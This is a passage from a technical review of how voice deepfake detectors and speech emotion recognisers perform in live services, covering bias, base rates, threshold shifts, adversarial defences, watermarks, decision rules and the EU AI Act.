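Yadav and colleagues also tested 21,855 recordings of people who stutter. They conclude that detectors treat these speakers unfairly, because the average equal error rate rose from 5.29% to 36.31% when stuttered speech replaced the fluent speech in ASVspoof 2019. That comparison changes the recording conditions as well as the speakers. The fluent speakers in Common Voice, who were also new to the detectors, provide a useful check:

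| Detector | Fluent men in their 20s flagged | Stuttered recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | 98.3% | 88.1% |
| wav2vec2 with AASIST | 27.0% | 70.0% |
| Spec-ResNet | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| PS3DT | 74.9% | 52.0% |
| LFCC-GMM | 100% | 97.3% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 85.4% | 87.4% |

Four of the six detectors flagged the fluent men more often than the stuttered speech, so most of the apparent bias against stuttering may come from unfamiliar recordings. But the wav2vec2 detector flagged stuttered speech much more often, which matters because it was by far the most accurate on ASVspoof 2019. Even at the threshold that reduced its false alarms on fluent men to 2.7%, it flagged 25.0% of the stuttered recordings. The two collections differ in more than fluency, so a better test would compare people who do and don't stutter under the same recording conditions.

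### Breathy and creaky voices

Strong emotion can make a voice breathy or tense, and a detector might confuse an unusual voice quality with synthesis. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) used software to make genuine and synthetic recordings sound, for example, breathy or creaky, while keeping the words and largely preserving the speaker's identity. They then trained a detector called DF-Arena to sort speech into four groups: genuine, synthetic, and converted versions of each.

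In a test on recordings held back from ASVspoof 5 (the 2024 edition), the detector mistook 106 of 2,000 unprocessed genuine recordings (5%) for synthetic ones. It mistook 683 of 2,000 converted genuine recordings (34%) for converted synthetic ones. It almost never confused converted speech with unprocessed speech, so it was much better at detecting conversion than at telling whether the original speech was genuine.

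This doesn't show that detectors flag people with naturally breathy or creaky voices, because the software rebuilds the whole recording and the detector may respond to traces of that process. The result is more directly relevant to callers whose speech passes through software that changes its sound. Training the detector on one kind of processing also didn't stop it from rejecting genuine speech processed another way. A two-group version trained on voice-quality conversion accepted only 12% of genuine recordings cleaned up by Sidon, a speech restoration program. Adding restored speech to its training data raised this to 88%.

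### Sensitivity to the individual speaker

Dar and Ross suggest that detectors may partly rely on who is speaking. In July 2026 they proposed a score meant to identify recordings for which this is a problem. It starts from a detector's log-odds ℓ for a recording and adjusts them according to how closely the speaker's voiceprint matches those of ten other people:

pᵢ = σ(ℓ + 5cᵢ)

Here σ converts log-odds back into a probability, and cᵢ is the similarity to person i. The score is the spread of the middle half of the ten resulting probabilities. With AASIST on ASVspoof 2019, the median score was 29 times higher for recordings the detector got wrong than for those it got right.

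Much of that gap probably reflects the detector's uncertainty rather than the speaker's identity. Suppose two reference speakers have similarities of 0 and 0.2. If the detector's original probability is 50%, the adjusted probabilities are 50% and 73%. If the original probability is 0.25%, they are 0.25% and 0.68%. The same difference in similarity has a large effect only when the original probability is near 50%, where detectors make more mistakes.

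A direct comparison supports this reading, as the identity score picked out wrong decisions only slightly better than a simple measure of the detector's confidence. For AASIST, the identity score had a 95.4% chance of ranking a wrong decision above a right one, compared with 93.6% for the confidence measure. On ASVspoof 2021, the figures were 84.3% and 81.3%.

For each detector, Dar and Ross also took 500 genuine recordings it had classified correctly and changed the speaker's identity. AASIST's estimated probability of a fake changed by an average of 0.107 for recordings with high identity scores and 0.006 for those with low ones. But high-scoring recordings tend to be closer to the threshold, where any change in the sound could have a larger effect on the probability. The test also had no control conversion that kept the speaker's identity. The study covers only two detectors, doesn't divide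 speakers into demographic groups and doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so it can't show who is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

### Distressed and depressed speakers

The comparisons above group speakers by gender, age, accent, language or stuttering, but not by distress or depression. The closest resource is *HCFD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake speech in healthcare. It uses recordings from studies of depression, Alzheimer's disease and dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles), and creates fakes with neural codecs, which compress and then rebuild speech.

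One of its sources is DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 people, which *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022) also uses. Each participant filled in a depression questionnaire but wasn't necessarily depressed. An overall detection rate on these interviews therefore couldn't show whether depression causes false alarms. Researchers would need to compare the false-alarm rates of people with high and low questionnaire scores, using the same detection threshold and similar recording conditions.

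Emotion could raise or lower a detector's fake score. AASIST and RawNet2 gave higher fake scores to genuine speech that became more agitated, so they may mistake panicked callers for fakes. This result is little evidence of how they would score a depressed person who speaks quietly and with little variation. For acute distress, the most informative test would compare calm and distressed recordings of the same people, made on the same phones, because differences between speakers and recording conditions can easily be larger than any effect of emotion.

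## How much detector accuracy survives in live service?

Test collections often contain more fakes than genuine recordings, but a service that screens every call will probably receive very few altered ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 calls are altered. A detector that misses 10% of altered calls and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones would catch 45 of the 50 but also flag 995 genuine calls, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. If both error rates were 1%, about a third of its alarms would be correct.

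The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of calls that are altered, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on π:

| Altered calls per 10,000 | Alarms that are right, both error rates 10% | Alarms that are right, both error rates 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 50 | 4% | 33% |
| 500 | 32% | 84% |

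The figure of 50 is an assumption, and published statistics don't provide a better one. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, the security company Pindrop reports that AI-driven attacks on its customers rose by 1,680% between late 2024 and June 2026, without disclosing the starting number. The same article cites a forecast of 145 million deepfake fraud attempts in 2026, which covers faces as well as voices. Both figures also concern fraud, and people may alter the emotion in a call much less often than they impersonate someone.

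When altered calls are rare, false alarms matter much more than misses. In the first example, eliminating misses would raise the share of correct alarms only from 4.3% to 4.8%. With a 10% miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half the alarms to be correct.

### Recordings from social media

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on recordings that people had come across and suspected of being fake. Most came from social media users and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service. The audio part has 1,820 files in 42 languages, 710 of them fake. The team tested three open detectors as published, then trained them further on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest:

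| Detector | EER as published | EER after further training | False-alarm rate after training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 55.2% | 17.0% | 11.8% | 23.9% |
| RawNet2 | 48.2% | 20.9% | 9.2% | 33.4% |
| P3 (self-supervised encoder) | 43.0% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 18.2% |

The last two figures for RawNet2 are reversed from the published table. The model's published precision and accuracy fit the data only if the table treats genuine speech as the class to be detected.

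As published, all three detectors were close to guessing. At its default threshold, P3 flagged every recording, so it had no misses but a false-alarm rate of 100%. Further training on about 1,100 labelled recordings helped a lot, but a service might need a similar number from its own setting.

Chandra and colleagues also tested eight commercial audio detectors in the versions available in December 2024. Their contracts prevent them from saying which company made which detector. The best one classified 89% of the files correctly. It caught 84% of the fakes, and 89% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 7%. If 50 of 10,000 calls were altered, the same detector would raise 42 correct alarms and about 660 false ones, so only 6% of its alarms would be correct.

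Some features of the test probably inflated the commercial detectors' scores. When the labelling team couldn't trace a recording to its source, it labelled the recording fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The team also dropped recordings it couldn't label. But people submitted recordings because they were hard to judge, so the collection may be harder than an ordinary stream of calls. The detectors are also nearly two years old.

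The best open detector reached 86% accuracy after further training, close to the best commercial detector's 89%. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the vendors' advantage may come mainly from their training data. If so, buyers should care more about whether that data resembles their own calls than about the detector's design.

### Role-played calls to a call centre

Of these tests, the closest to live service is Microsoft's, reported in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025). Eighty people role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents, partly following scripts and partly improvising. They used ten text-to-speech tools, at least 16 types of phone and five types of loudspeaker. Some sent the synthetic voice directly into the call, while others played it through a loudspeaker next to the phone.

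The system that the team judged best overall caught 88.2% of the directly injected fakes and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, with the threshold set so that 1% of genuine recordings raised an alarm. Playback adds the sound of the loudspeaker and the room, which may mask traces of synthesis. At these rates, roughly three in ten alarms would be correct in the example with 50 altered calls in 10,000.

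This result is much better than the open detectors' results on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, and none of the role-played calls were in the training data. But the test had only 1,143 genuine segments, so the 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to about 11 of them, possibly from only a few people. The metric also relies on a threshold chosen using the test recordings, which a service can't do for future calls. The role players also weren't at risk of losing an income, so the genuine recordings may contain little real distress.

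Realistic training data seems to explain much of the success. Delgado and colleagues sent synthetic speech through real phone calls and trained detectors on the resulting audio. On the role-played calls, this improved detection more than adding a much larger amount of speech processed by vocoders and neural codecs. A small model with 3.6 million parameters detected 89.4% of the injected fakes, slightly more than the 318-million-parameter system, but it did worse on loudspeaker playback.

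In the same experiment, the equal error rate (EER) was a poor guide to performance at a low false-alarm rate. On ASVspoof 2019, the larger system had an EER of 5.1% and missed 10.5% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. On most of ASVspoof 5 (the 2024 edition), its EER was lower, at 3.8%, but it missed 33.8% of fakes at the same false-alarm rate.

### What vendors claim

Vendors report much lower error rates. Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026) says the company's detector ranked first on the public leaderboard Speech DF Arena on 19 August 2026, with an average EER of 1.104% over 14 datasets. Biometric Update's *Aurigin's real-time audio deepfake detection defends against phone, video call fraud* reports 97.7% accuracy for a model from the Swiss company Aurigin.ai, based on an EER of 2.3% with three seconds of audio.

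Both companies calculate accuracy as 100% minus the EER. This is arithmetically correct at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, but it is a poor guide to performance in a service where fakes are rare. If 50 of 10,000 calls were altered, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.5% accurate. At an EER of 2.3%, about one alarm in six would be for an altered call, and at 1.104%, about three in ten.

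An average EER allows a different threshold for each dataset. Modulate's page also reports a pooled EER, which combines the datasets and so requires one threshold for all of them. Modulate leads on both measures, but the second- and third-place companies swap, so the choice of measure can affect a buyer's decision.

Good results on many datasets can also overstate how well a detector handles unfamiliar speech. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská et al., 2026) audited 39 datasets and found that many draw their genuine speech from the same sources, so a detector may have trained on the same voices or recording conditions that appear in a supposedly separate test. Average scores can hide poor performance on some kinds of speech, too. *DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das et al., 2026) compared more than 400 detector models and reports that strong ones often had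 severe biases related to audio quality, gender and language.

The vendors' figures may be right, and newer products may well be better than those tested in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. But a leaderboard of research datasets can't show how well they perform on a particular service's calls.

### A threshold set in advance

A detector can keep much of its ability to rank recordings and still become unusable because its scores have shifted. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured this with a common detector that combines an XLS-R encoder with AASIST. They set its threshold on ASVspoof 2019, then applied it unchanged to two other collections:

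| Test speech | EER | False-alarm rate at the old threshold | Miss rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild (online clips of public figures) | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |

At its original threshold, the detector flagged almost four in five genuine clips, far more than the one in nine that its EER of 11.2% might suggest. With the same error rates in the example with 10,000 calls, it would catch nearly all 50 altered ones but raise more than 7,800 false alarms. This shift is much larger than those in the EMOSHIFT tests, where the threshold stayed fixed and only the emotion changed.

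One obvious remedy is to rescale the scores, for example by subtracting their new average and dividing by their new spread. Zhou and Wang prove that this can't change the EER. If g is any function that always increases with the score s, then for every threshold τ

g(s) ≥ τ exactly when s ≥ g⁻¹(τ)

so the rescaled scores allow only the same divisions between genuine and fake as before. Rescaling can still move the threshold to a better place, but in this case it moved it to a worse one, and the false-alarm rate on In-the-Wild rose to 89.9%.

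Another method assumes that the quarter of recordings with the most genuine-looking scores are genuine and the quarter with the least are fake, then fits a new threshold to those guesses. On In-the-Wild, where 37% of recordings are fake, this reduced the false alarm rate from 78.7% to 47.3%, with a miss rate of 1.5%. On the ASVspoof 2021 sample, where 96% are fake, it made the detector pass every recording as genuine. Zhou and Wang didn't test the opposite imbalance, which is what a live service has. If nearly every call is genuine, the method would wrongly treat about a quarter of calls as fake when setting the threshold.

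The study covers one detector, trained on a collection with little variety. If a detector is trained on phone calls, its scores should shift less when a service uses it on phone calls. But a new headset or phone network could still shift them, and an operator without labelled examples would struggle to tell whether a rise in alarms came from the equipment or from more altered calls.

### Phone lines, noise and conferencing software

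On an internet call, software may suppress background noise and remove echoes before compressing the speech. Some of the compressed data can be lost in transit. Software on the receiving end then adjusts the volume and may reconstruct missing high frequencies. Each step can remove traces that a detector needs or add new ones.

Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, played genuine and synthetic speech through seven communication platforms, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived. Because they had each recording before and after transmission, they could measure the effect of the channel more directly than a comparison of two collections would. They used the same detector design as Zhou and Wang and varied its training data:

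| Training data | EER before transmission | Average EER after transmission |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 51.2% | 49.4% |
| CD-ADD (the best public collection overall) | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| Their own speech, before transmission | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| Their own speech, after transmission | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Both versions | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| Both versions, with matched sounds | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Transmission more than doubled the errors of the detector trained on untransmitted speech. Its equal error rate ranged from 6.8% to 20.4% across transmission conditions, so a test on one platform may not predict accuracy on another. But detectors trained on the public collections did badly even before transmission, which suggests that the change of speakers, generators and recordings reduced their accuracy more than the channel did.

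The method in the last row uses the fact that transmission distorts short moments of sound more than it distorts whole phonemes. The system averages the encoder's output over each phoneme, which gives p for the original recording and p′ for the transmitted version. Training then minimises

Loss = ½(L + L′) + λ‖p − p′‖²

L and L′ are the penalties for misclassifying the two versions, and the last term, weighted by λ, penalises differences between them. The detector therefore learns to rely on features that survive transmission.

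In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the detectors with further training were also about 8% less accurate on clips with background noise and 18% less accurate on clips with background music. With music, the miss rate rose by 26%. A caller with a radio on could therefore be harder to check, even if they weren't trying to hide anything. In the same study, accuracy was about 7% lower for languages other than English.

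### Decisions within seconds

A detector on a live call has to work with the speech that has arrived so far. *SENTRY* (2026) describes a system designed to give a running verdict within the first seconds, partly because large numbers of synthetic callers could keep a call centre too busy to serve real ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), from the detection company UncovAI, notes that most detectors instead expect a complete recording.

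An early verdict can miss an alteration that starts later. Someone could begin a call normally and switch on emotional conversion only when the conversation reaches the question that matters. Checking the whole call avoids this problem but creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a detector checks a five-minute call one second at a time and wrongly flags 1% of genuine seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

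1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Chinchmalatpure and colleagues suggest averaging the detector's output over several seconds, or raising an alert only when the detector has flagged enough recent seconds. This would remove most isolated errors. It would help less when errors cluster, for instance when the detector repeatedly and wrongly flags a particular voice or microphone.

Two detectors raised few false alarms in a small test on ordinary conversation. In *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), they searched 40 unedited one-minute excerpts from recorded meetings for fake passages and wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.4% of the seconds. The confidence intervals for both figures reach down to zero, which suggests that most of the flagged seconds came from a few excerpts. The detectors may have repeatedly flagged the same few speakers or microphones.

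This result shows that detectors can avoid high false-alarm rates on conversational speech. The excerpts contained no fakes, so it doesn't show how many the detectors would miss, and a detector that flags almost nothing will also have few false alarms. The paper leaves finding short inserted passages from an unfamiliar generator to future work.

### New generators

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a survey of the field, describes unfamiliar generation methods as the hardest problem for detectors, even when those methods don't produce high-quality speech.

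In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) examined this question using results from an earlier study, which tested three detectors on more than 160 sets of fakes, released between 2019 and 2024, paired with nine collections of genuine speech. They focused on the strongest detector, whose errors were fairly low for fakes released up to 2022 but rose sharply for those from 2024. Meetings, interviews and social media clips were harder to classify than read speech. Because the fakes from different years also come from different collections, the age of the generators may not account for the whole rise.

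Berisha and colleagues call the underlying problem "coverage debt". Suppose a detector has to handle ten phone models, five kinds of background, six codecs and ten generators. That makes 3,000 combinations, and each new generator adds 300. Developers can't collect recordings of every combination, and some of the most relevant recordings, such as banking calls, are unavailable for legal or practical reasons.

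The calculation would be less discouraging if detectors could apply what they learn from one combination to others. Berisha and colleagues doubt that they can, because the remaining differences between real and synthetic speech vary from one setting to the next. In the Microsoft experiment, however, training on automated phone calls made with two smartphones improved results on role-played calls made with many other devices, which gives some reason for optimism. The experiment doesn't show that such training would work against later generators.

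People trying to evade a detector can adjust their software to remove the traces the detector relies on, so accuracy will probably be lower against them than in tests where nobody tried to evade it.

### Legitimate alteration

Even when a detector correctly flags a manipulated voice, the speaker may not be trying to deceive anyone. Companies use noise suppression to make calls clearer and accent conversion to make speakers easier to understand. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company, has worked on softening angry callers' voices to protect its staff. Chinchmalatpure and colleagues mention dubbing and accessibility among the legitimate uses of voice conversion. Someone who uses a converter because of a speech impairment might set off a detector on every call.

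Voice softening complicates emotion monitoring because the call centre itself applies this form of emotional voice conversion. If the emotion recogniser receives the softened audio, it may label a furious caller as calm. A detector that receives the same audio may correctly flag it as converted, even though the caller did not alter it.

Some training methods can make this harder to avoid. Delgado and colleagues passed genuine speech through vocoders and neural codecs and labelled the results as fake. This gave them many training examples and improved detection of synthetic voices, but it also trains a detector to treat the processing as evidence of a fake, whatever its purpose. Call-centre software that rebuilds speech with similar components might therefore trigger alarms. Ordinary noise suppression may have less effect if it only filters the original sound, though the restoration program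 Sidon caused one detector to reject most genuine recordings in the test described earlier.

Legitimate processing can quickly outnumber deceptive alteration. Suppose that, of 10,000 calls, 50 are deceptive and another 500 pass through accent conversion or voice softening. If a detector flags 90% of all converted speech and 1% of the rest, the alarms would be:

| Type of call | Calls | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
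| Deceptively altered | 50 | 45 |
| Legitimately converted | 500 | 450 |
| Not converted | 9,450 | about 95 |

Fewer than 8% of the alarms would involve deception, compared with 31% if nobody used legitimate conversion. A more sensitive detector wouldn't solve this, because it would catch more of both kinds of conversion. The figure of 500 is invented, and the real number will depend on which software the callers and the service use.

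*RTCFake* doesn't settle how much legitimate processing raises false alarms, because it reports only EERs and not separate error rates at a fixed threshold.

### Inside an emotion-monitoring service

None of the field tests above ran a detector inside an emotion-monitoring service or reported separate results for emotional voice conversion. The Microsoft experiment comes closest because it used phone calls, but its fakes were synthetic voices made for fraud. Detectors trained on text-to-speech often did badly on converted speech in the laboratory, so they might miss more converted calls. A live service would also receive calls from distressed people, who are scarce or absent in the genuine recordings of these tests.

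Part of a detector's performance would be easy to measure in such a service. If a detector flags a share A of all calls, then

f ≤ A / (1 − π)

because false alarms can't outnumber all alarms. When altered calls are rare, a service that sees alarms on 3% of its calls knows that its false-alarm rate is not much above 3%. Live traffic gives no similar limit on the miss rate, because a missed call looks like any other genuine call in the records. To measure misses, testers would have to place calls with known emotional alterations through the same lines and software that real callers use.

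## What can operators do, and what does the law require?

If such test calls show that conversion often changes the emotion label or gets past the detector, the operator can make the recogniser more robust, control how the sound reaches it, or limit how its score is used in decisions. Most published defences take the first approach, and nearly all of those target computed perturbations or general distortion, not emotional voice conversion.

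### Training on altered speech

Adversarial training adds altered clips to the training data under their correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, tested two versions on an Italian collection with 68 speakers and seven emotions. The ordinary version trains on genuine and altered clips together. The other also penalises any difference between the network's internal description of a genuine clip, v, and that of its altered copy, v′:

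Loss = 0.4 L(x) + 0.4 L(x′) + 0.2 ‖v − v′‖

L is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The table gives the share of clips labelled correctly, averaged over the emotions, with the strongest of five attack levels:

| Network | No defence, genuine speech | Ordinary version, genuine | Ordinary version, altered | With the extra penalty, genuine | With the extra penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
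| Four-layer network | 83.6% | 88.0% | 57.0% | 75.2% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.3% | 84.5% | 67.8% | 73.4% | 49.8% |
| VGG-16 | 83.6% | 87.0% | 71.6% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

Ordinary adversarial training made the networks slightly better on genuine speech, probably because it gave them more data. The extra penalty helped against altered speech in 11 of 15 combinations of network and attack level, but it did worse than the ordinary version on genuine speech in all 15. An operator who used the penalty would therefore get more errors in everyday use, in exchange for protection against an attack that might not happen.

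The attacks in this test took a single step and changed spectrograms rather than the audio itself. Retrained encoders still misclassified about two-thirds of clips under the four stronger waveform attacks that Mousavi and colleagues used.

Gao and colleagues tried the same defence against their voice distortions. After training on all three distortions, their best recogniser scored 64.6%, compared with 78.1% on undistorted speech before any attack. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 64.6% comes from distorted clips, clean clips or both. If it comes from clean clips, the drop shows how much accuracy the defence loses on undistorted speech, not how well it works against distortion. Training and testing also used the same distortions.

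Operators can also clean the audio before the recogniser processes it. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* attacked a two-class recogniser with faint café, meeting-room and station noise, then trained a generative adversarial network to remove it. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the attacks raised the error rate to 66–70%, and cleaning lowered it to 46–49%, close to the 44% without an attack. Adding random noise to the training data helped much less. But the cleaning network had been trained on the same three noises, and the paper notes that both this method and adversarial training require knowledge of the type of attack in advance.

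None of this deals with backdoors. Huang and colleagues point out that robustness work on emotion recognition has concentrated on noise and perturbations rather than on poisoned training data. An operator can at least count the labels and listen to a sample of clips.

### Which label should converted speech carry?

Developers already train recognisers on converted speech, though for other reasons. In *Textless and Non-Parallel Speech-to-Speech Emotion Style Transfer* (2025), 5,000 converted clips per emotion improved a recogniser's performance on IEMOCAP by a relative 3.69%. *CO-VADA* (2025) describes a fairness method that changes the speaker's identity but keeps the emotion label, so that the recogniser relies less on who is talking.

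Neither tests resistance to emotional conversion, and the first could reduce it. If a sad clip converted to happy is labelled "happy", the recogniser learns to accept the conversion. To counter this, the clip would have to be labelled "sad", which would help only if the recogniser could find traces of the original emotion. Weak conversions do leave some, but good ones would give the recogniser almost identical sounds under different labels, and it might become less accurate on people who really are happy. It may be safer to use converted clips to train a separate "altered" output, in effect building a detector into the recogniser.

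### Passing the audio through a codec

A neural codec compresses speech by rounding it. It describes each moment as a vector, picks the nearest entry from a learned list, and repeats the step on whatever is left over:

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − Qₖ(rₖ)

Here rₖ is the remainder at step k and Qₖ(rₖ) is the entry the codec picks. A tiny perturbation may disappear in the rounding. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested this on speech-to-text only. They attacked two transcription models with full knowledge of the model but without allowing for the codec. The figures are word error rates:

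| Processing before transcription | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, then Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs removed most of the damage, while MP3 and Opus harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack had. The team then let the attacker account for the codec. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient. With a standard workaround, the codecs appeared to work very well, but only because the search for a perturbation had hardly progressed. When the attacker replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, errors rose substantially. A defence tested only against attackers who ignore it may therefore be much weaker than its test results suggest.

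The benefit for emotion recognition hasn't been measured. The codec's rounding might remove some of the breathiness or tension that a recogniser needs. It can't undo emotional conversion, because a good codec preserves pitch, loudness and timing. The codec would also leave its own traces, so an operator who uses one should run the manipulation detector on the original audio.

### Declining to score doubtful audio

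A recogniser can also withhold its label when its uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the general scheme, called selective prediction, in which such cases go to a human expert, a stronger model or further data collection.

In *Speech Emotion Recognition with a Reject Option*, Sridhar and Busso (2019) let a recogniser skip a quarter of the clips in MSP-Podcast, a collection of spontaneous emotional speech. Its F1-score on the rest rose by up to 25.71% with five emotions and 20.63% with eight. These gains are relative, so the five-emotion gain would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.50. Human raters had also agreed less about the rejected clips, which suggests that the recogniser was skipping speech that is ambiguous to people too.

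Letting a recogniser abstain when its confidence is low helps only if its low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong. *The Importance of Calibration* states this assumption explicitly for emotion recognisers. The assumption failed on one collection in *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, where rejecting the half of the recordings with the highest uncertainty lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%.

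A confidence threshold is likely to fail on manipulated speech. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a network correctly labelled an angry clip with a probability of 0.866. After a small perturbation, it labelled the clip "happiness" with a probability of 0.958. A service that accepted only labels above 0.9 would have rejected the genuine clip and accepted the altered one. A convincing emotional conversion could be labelled just as confidently.

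Another approach returns a set of labels. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to recognisers trained on IEMOCAP. The method measures on held-out clips how badly the true label tends to fit, sets a limit q, and then returns every emotion that fits within it:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

Here s measures how poorly label y fits clip x. With the risk level set at 10%, the set of predicted labels should contain the true label at least 90% of the time. An operator who sees "sad or neutral" is better warned of the uncertainty than one who sees only "neutral". But the guarantee is an average over all speech, so it can hold overall and fail for sad callers. It also assumes that new calls resemble the held-out clips, and converted calls may not.

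People in difficulty may also be more likely to produce ambiguous speech, so operators have to send speakers who get no score to a person rather than to the end of the queue.

### Controlling the recording and the call

A clinic can record patients on its own tablet, with an app that reads the built-in microphone directly. This prevents patients from using conversion software on their phones, but they could still act or hold a loudspeaker to the microphone. It also keeps the microphone constant, which may matter more in practice, because both recognisers and detectors perform worse in unfamiliar recording conditions. However, it would exclude people who can only phone in.

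STIR/SHAKEN, a call authentication standard that American phone companies use, attaches a signed statement about whether the caller is entitled to use the number shown. This helps against impostors, but it can't reveal that a benefit claimant is disguising their own distress, because the claimant is calling from their own number and the signature doesn't cover the sound of the call.

The best-supported measure is for the operator to compute a cryptographic signature when the call is recorded. People who handle the recording after the call have the easiest access to it, but most of them can't alter it undetected, because any later edit breaks the signature. The signature can't reveal a change made before the recording started, and an insider who controls the signing key can sign an altered file.

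Provenance records extend this idea by attaching a signed history of edits to a media file. They suit voice messages and uploaded evidence, but not ordinary phone calls, which transmit sound without a file to hold the history.

### How well watermarks survive

A watermark is a pattern in the sound that people shouldn't notice but a matching program can find. Developers train two neural networks together. One adds the mark, and the other tries to recover it after simulated processing has damaged the audio. According to *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), recent watermarks survive many kinds of conventional processing but remain vulnerable to neural codecs, vocoders and denoisers that were absent from their training. Adding two efficient neural codecs to the training made the paper's own watermark more robust to other codecs.

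Other recent comparisons mostly agree. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that AudioSeal, a widely used watermark, degraded severely when a neural codec rebuilt the speech, and that speed changes were hard for every method tested. In *DuraMark* (2026), AudioSeal did well against some neural codecs and vocoders but much worse against others. It and the other older watermarks did withstand two speech enhancement programs.

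Each of these papers also introduces a watermark that beats the older ones. DuraMark puts its watermark in the duration of the speech sounds, and detection stayed above 95% throughout. For a watermark built into the speech generator, *VocBulwark* (2026) reports 99.94% accuracy after time-stretching and 99.31% after cropping. The developers tested their own designs against processing they chose. None of the results covers emotional voice conversion, which rebuilds the sound and often changes its timing, the two kinds of damage that caused the most trouble. Prescott and colleagues cite earlier work in which voice conversion disrupted watermarks but left the words intact.

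The absence of a watermark is therefore only weak evidence that speech is genuine. The conversion software may not have added one, since anyone can run open-source software without it. Later processing may have destroyed the watermark, or the service may lack the right program to read it. Suppose 50 of 10,000 calls are converted, half of those 50 are given a watermark the service can read, and 80% of those watermarks survive the phone line. The service detects 20 converted calls. Of the other 9,980 calls, 30 are also converted, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that a call is converted only from 0.5% to 0.3%.

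A watermark that is present is better evidence of processing, though not of deceit, because accent converters and speech aids may carry one too.

### What a score may decide

Neither the emotion recognizer nor the manipulation detector is reliable enough to settle a case, so the most useful safeguard may be a rule about how operators act on the results, such as one against closing a case on a calm score or a manipulation alarm alone.

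The reason for the first half is that missing someone in danger usually costs far more than an unnecessary conversation. If C_m is the harm of a missed person and C_f the cost of a needless follow-up, following up is worthwhile whenever the chance p that the person needs help satisfies

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing a case of depression is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a service should clear people only when their chance of being depressed is below about 2%. If Kintsugi Voice screened a population in which 8.6% were depressed, about 3.5% of the people it cleared would be depressed, even if nobody had altered a recording. The factor of 50 is a value judgement, but a service that thinks it is too high should state its own.

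A false manipulation alarm does a different kind of harm, because the caller may lose a payment, face an investigation, or learn that nobody believed them. If the caller is also distressed, a service that closes the case both wrongly accuses them and leaves them without help. When altered calls are rare, most alarms are false. An alarm is a reason to find out more and to discard the emotion score, because the audio may have been altered, but it is not evidence about the caller's honesty.

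To find out more, operators need to use something that voice conversion can't change, such as the caller's words, the case history, a questionnaire or a call back on a known number. Trained staff can ask directly about safety and ask, without accusation, whether the caller uses any voice software. Listening alone is not enough, because a good conversion sounds cheerful to people too. None of the studies discussed here tested such a procedure, so its value is inferred from how the errors arise.

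A detector with 10% error rates would raise 1,040 alarms on 10,000 calls. At ten minutes each, the follow-up conversations would take staff about 173 hours. A service needs that staff time available to use the detector.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This definition covers voice analysis but generally not software that processes only a transcript. The preamble lists emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

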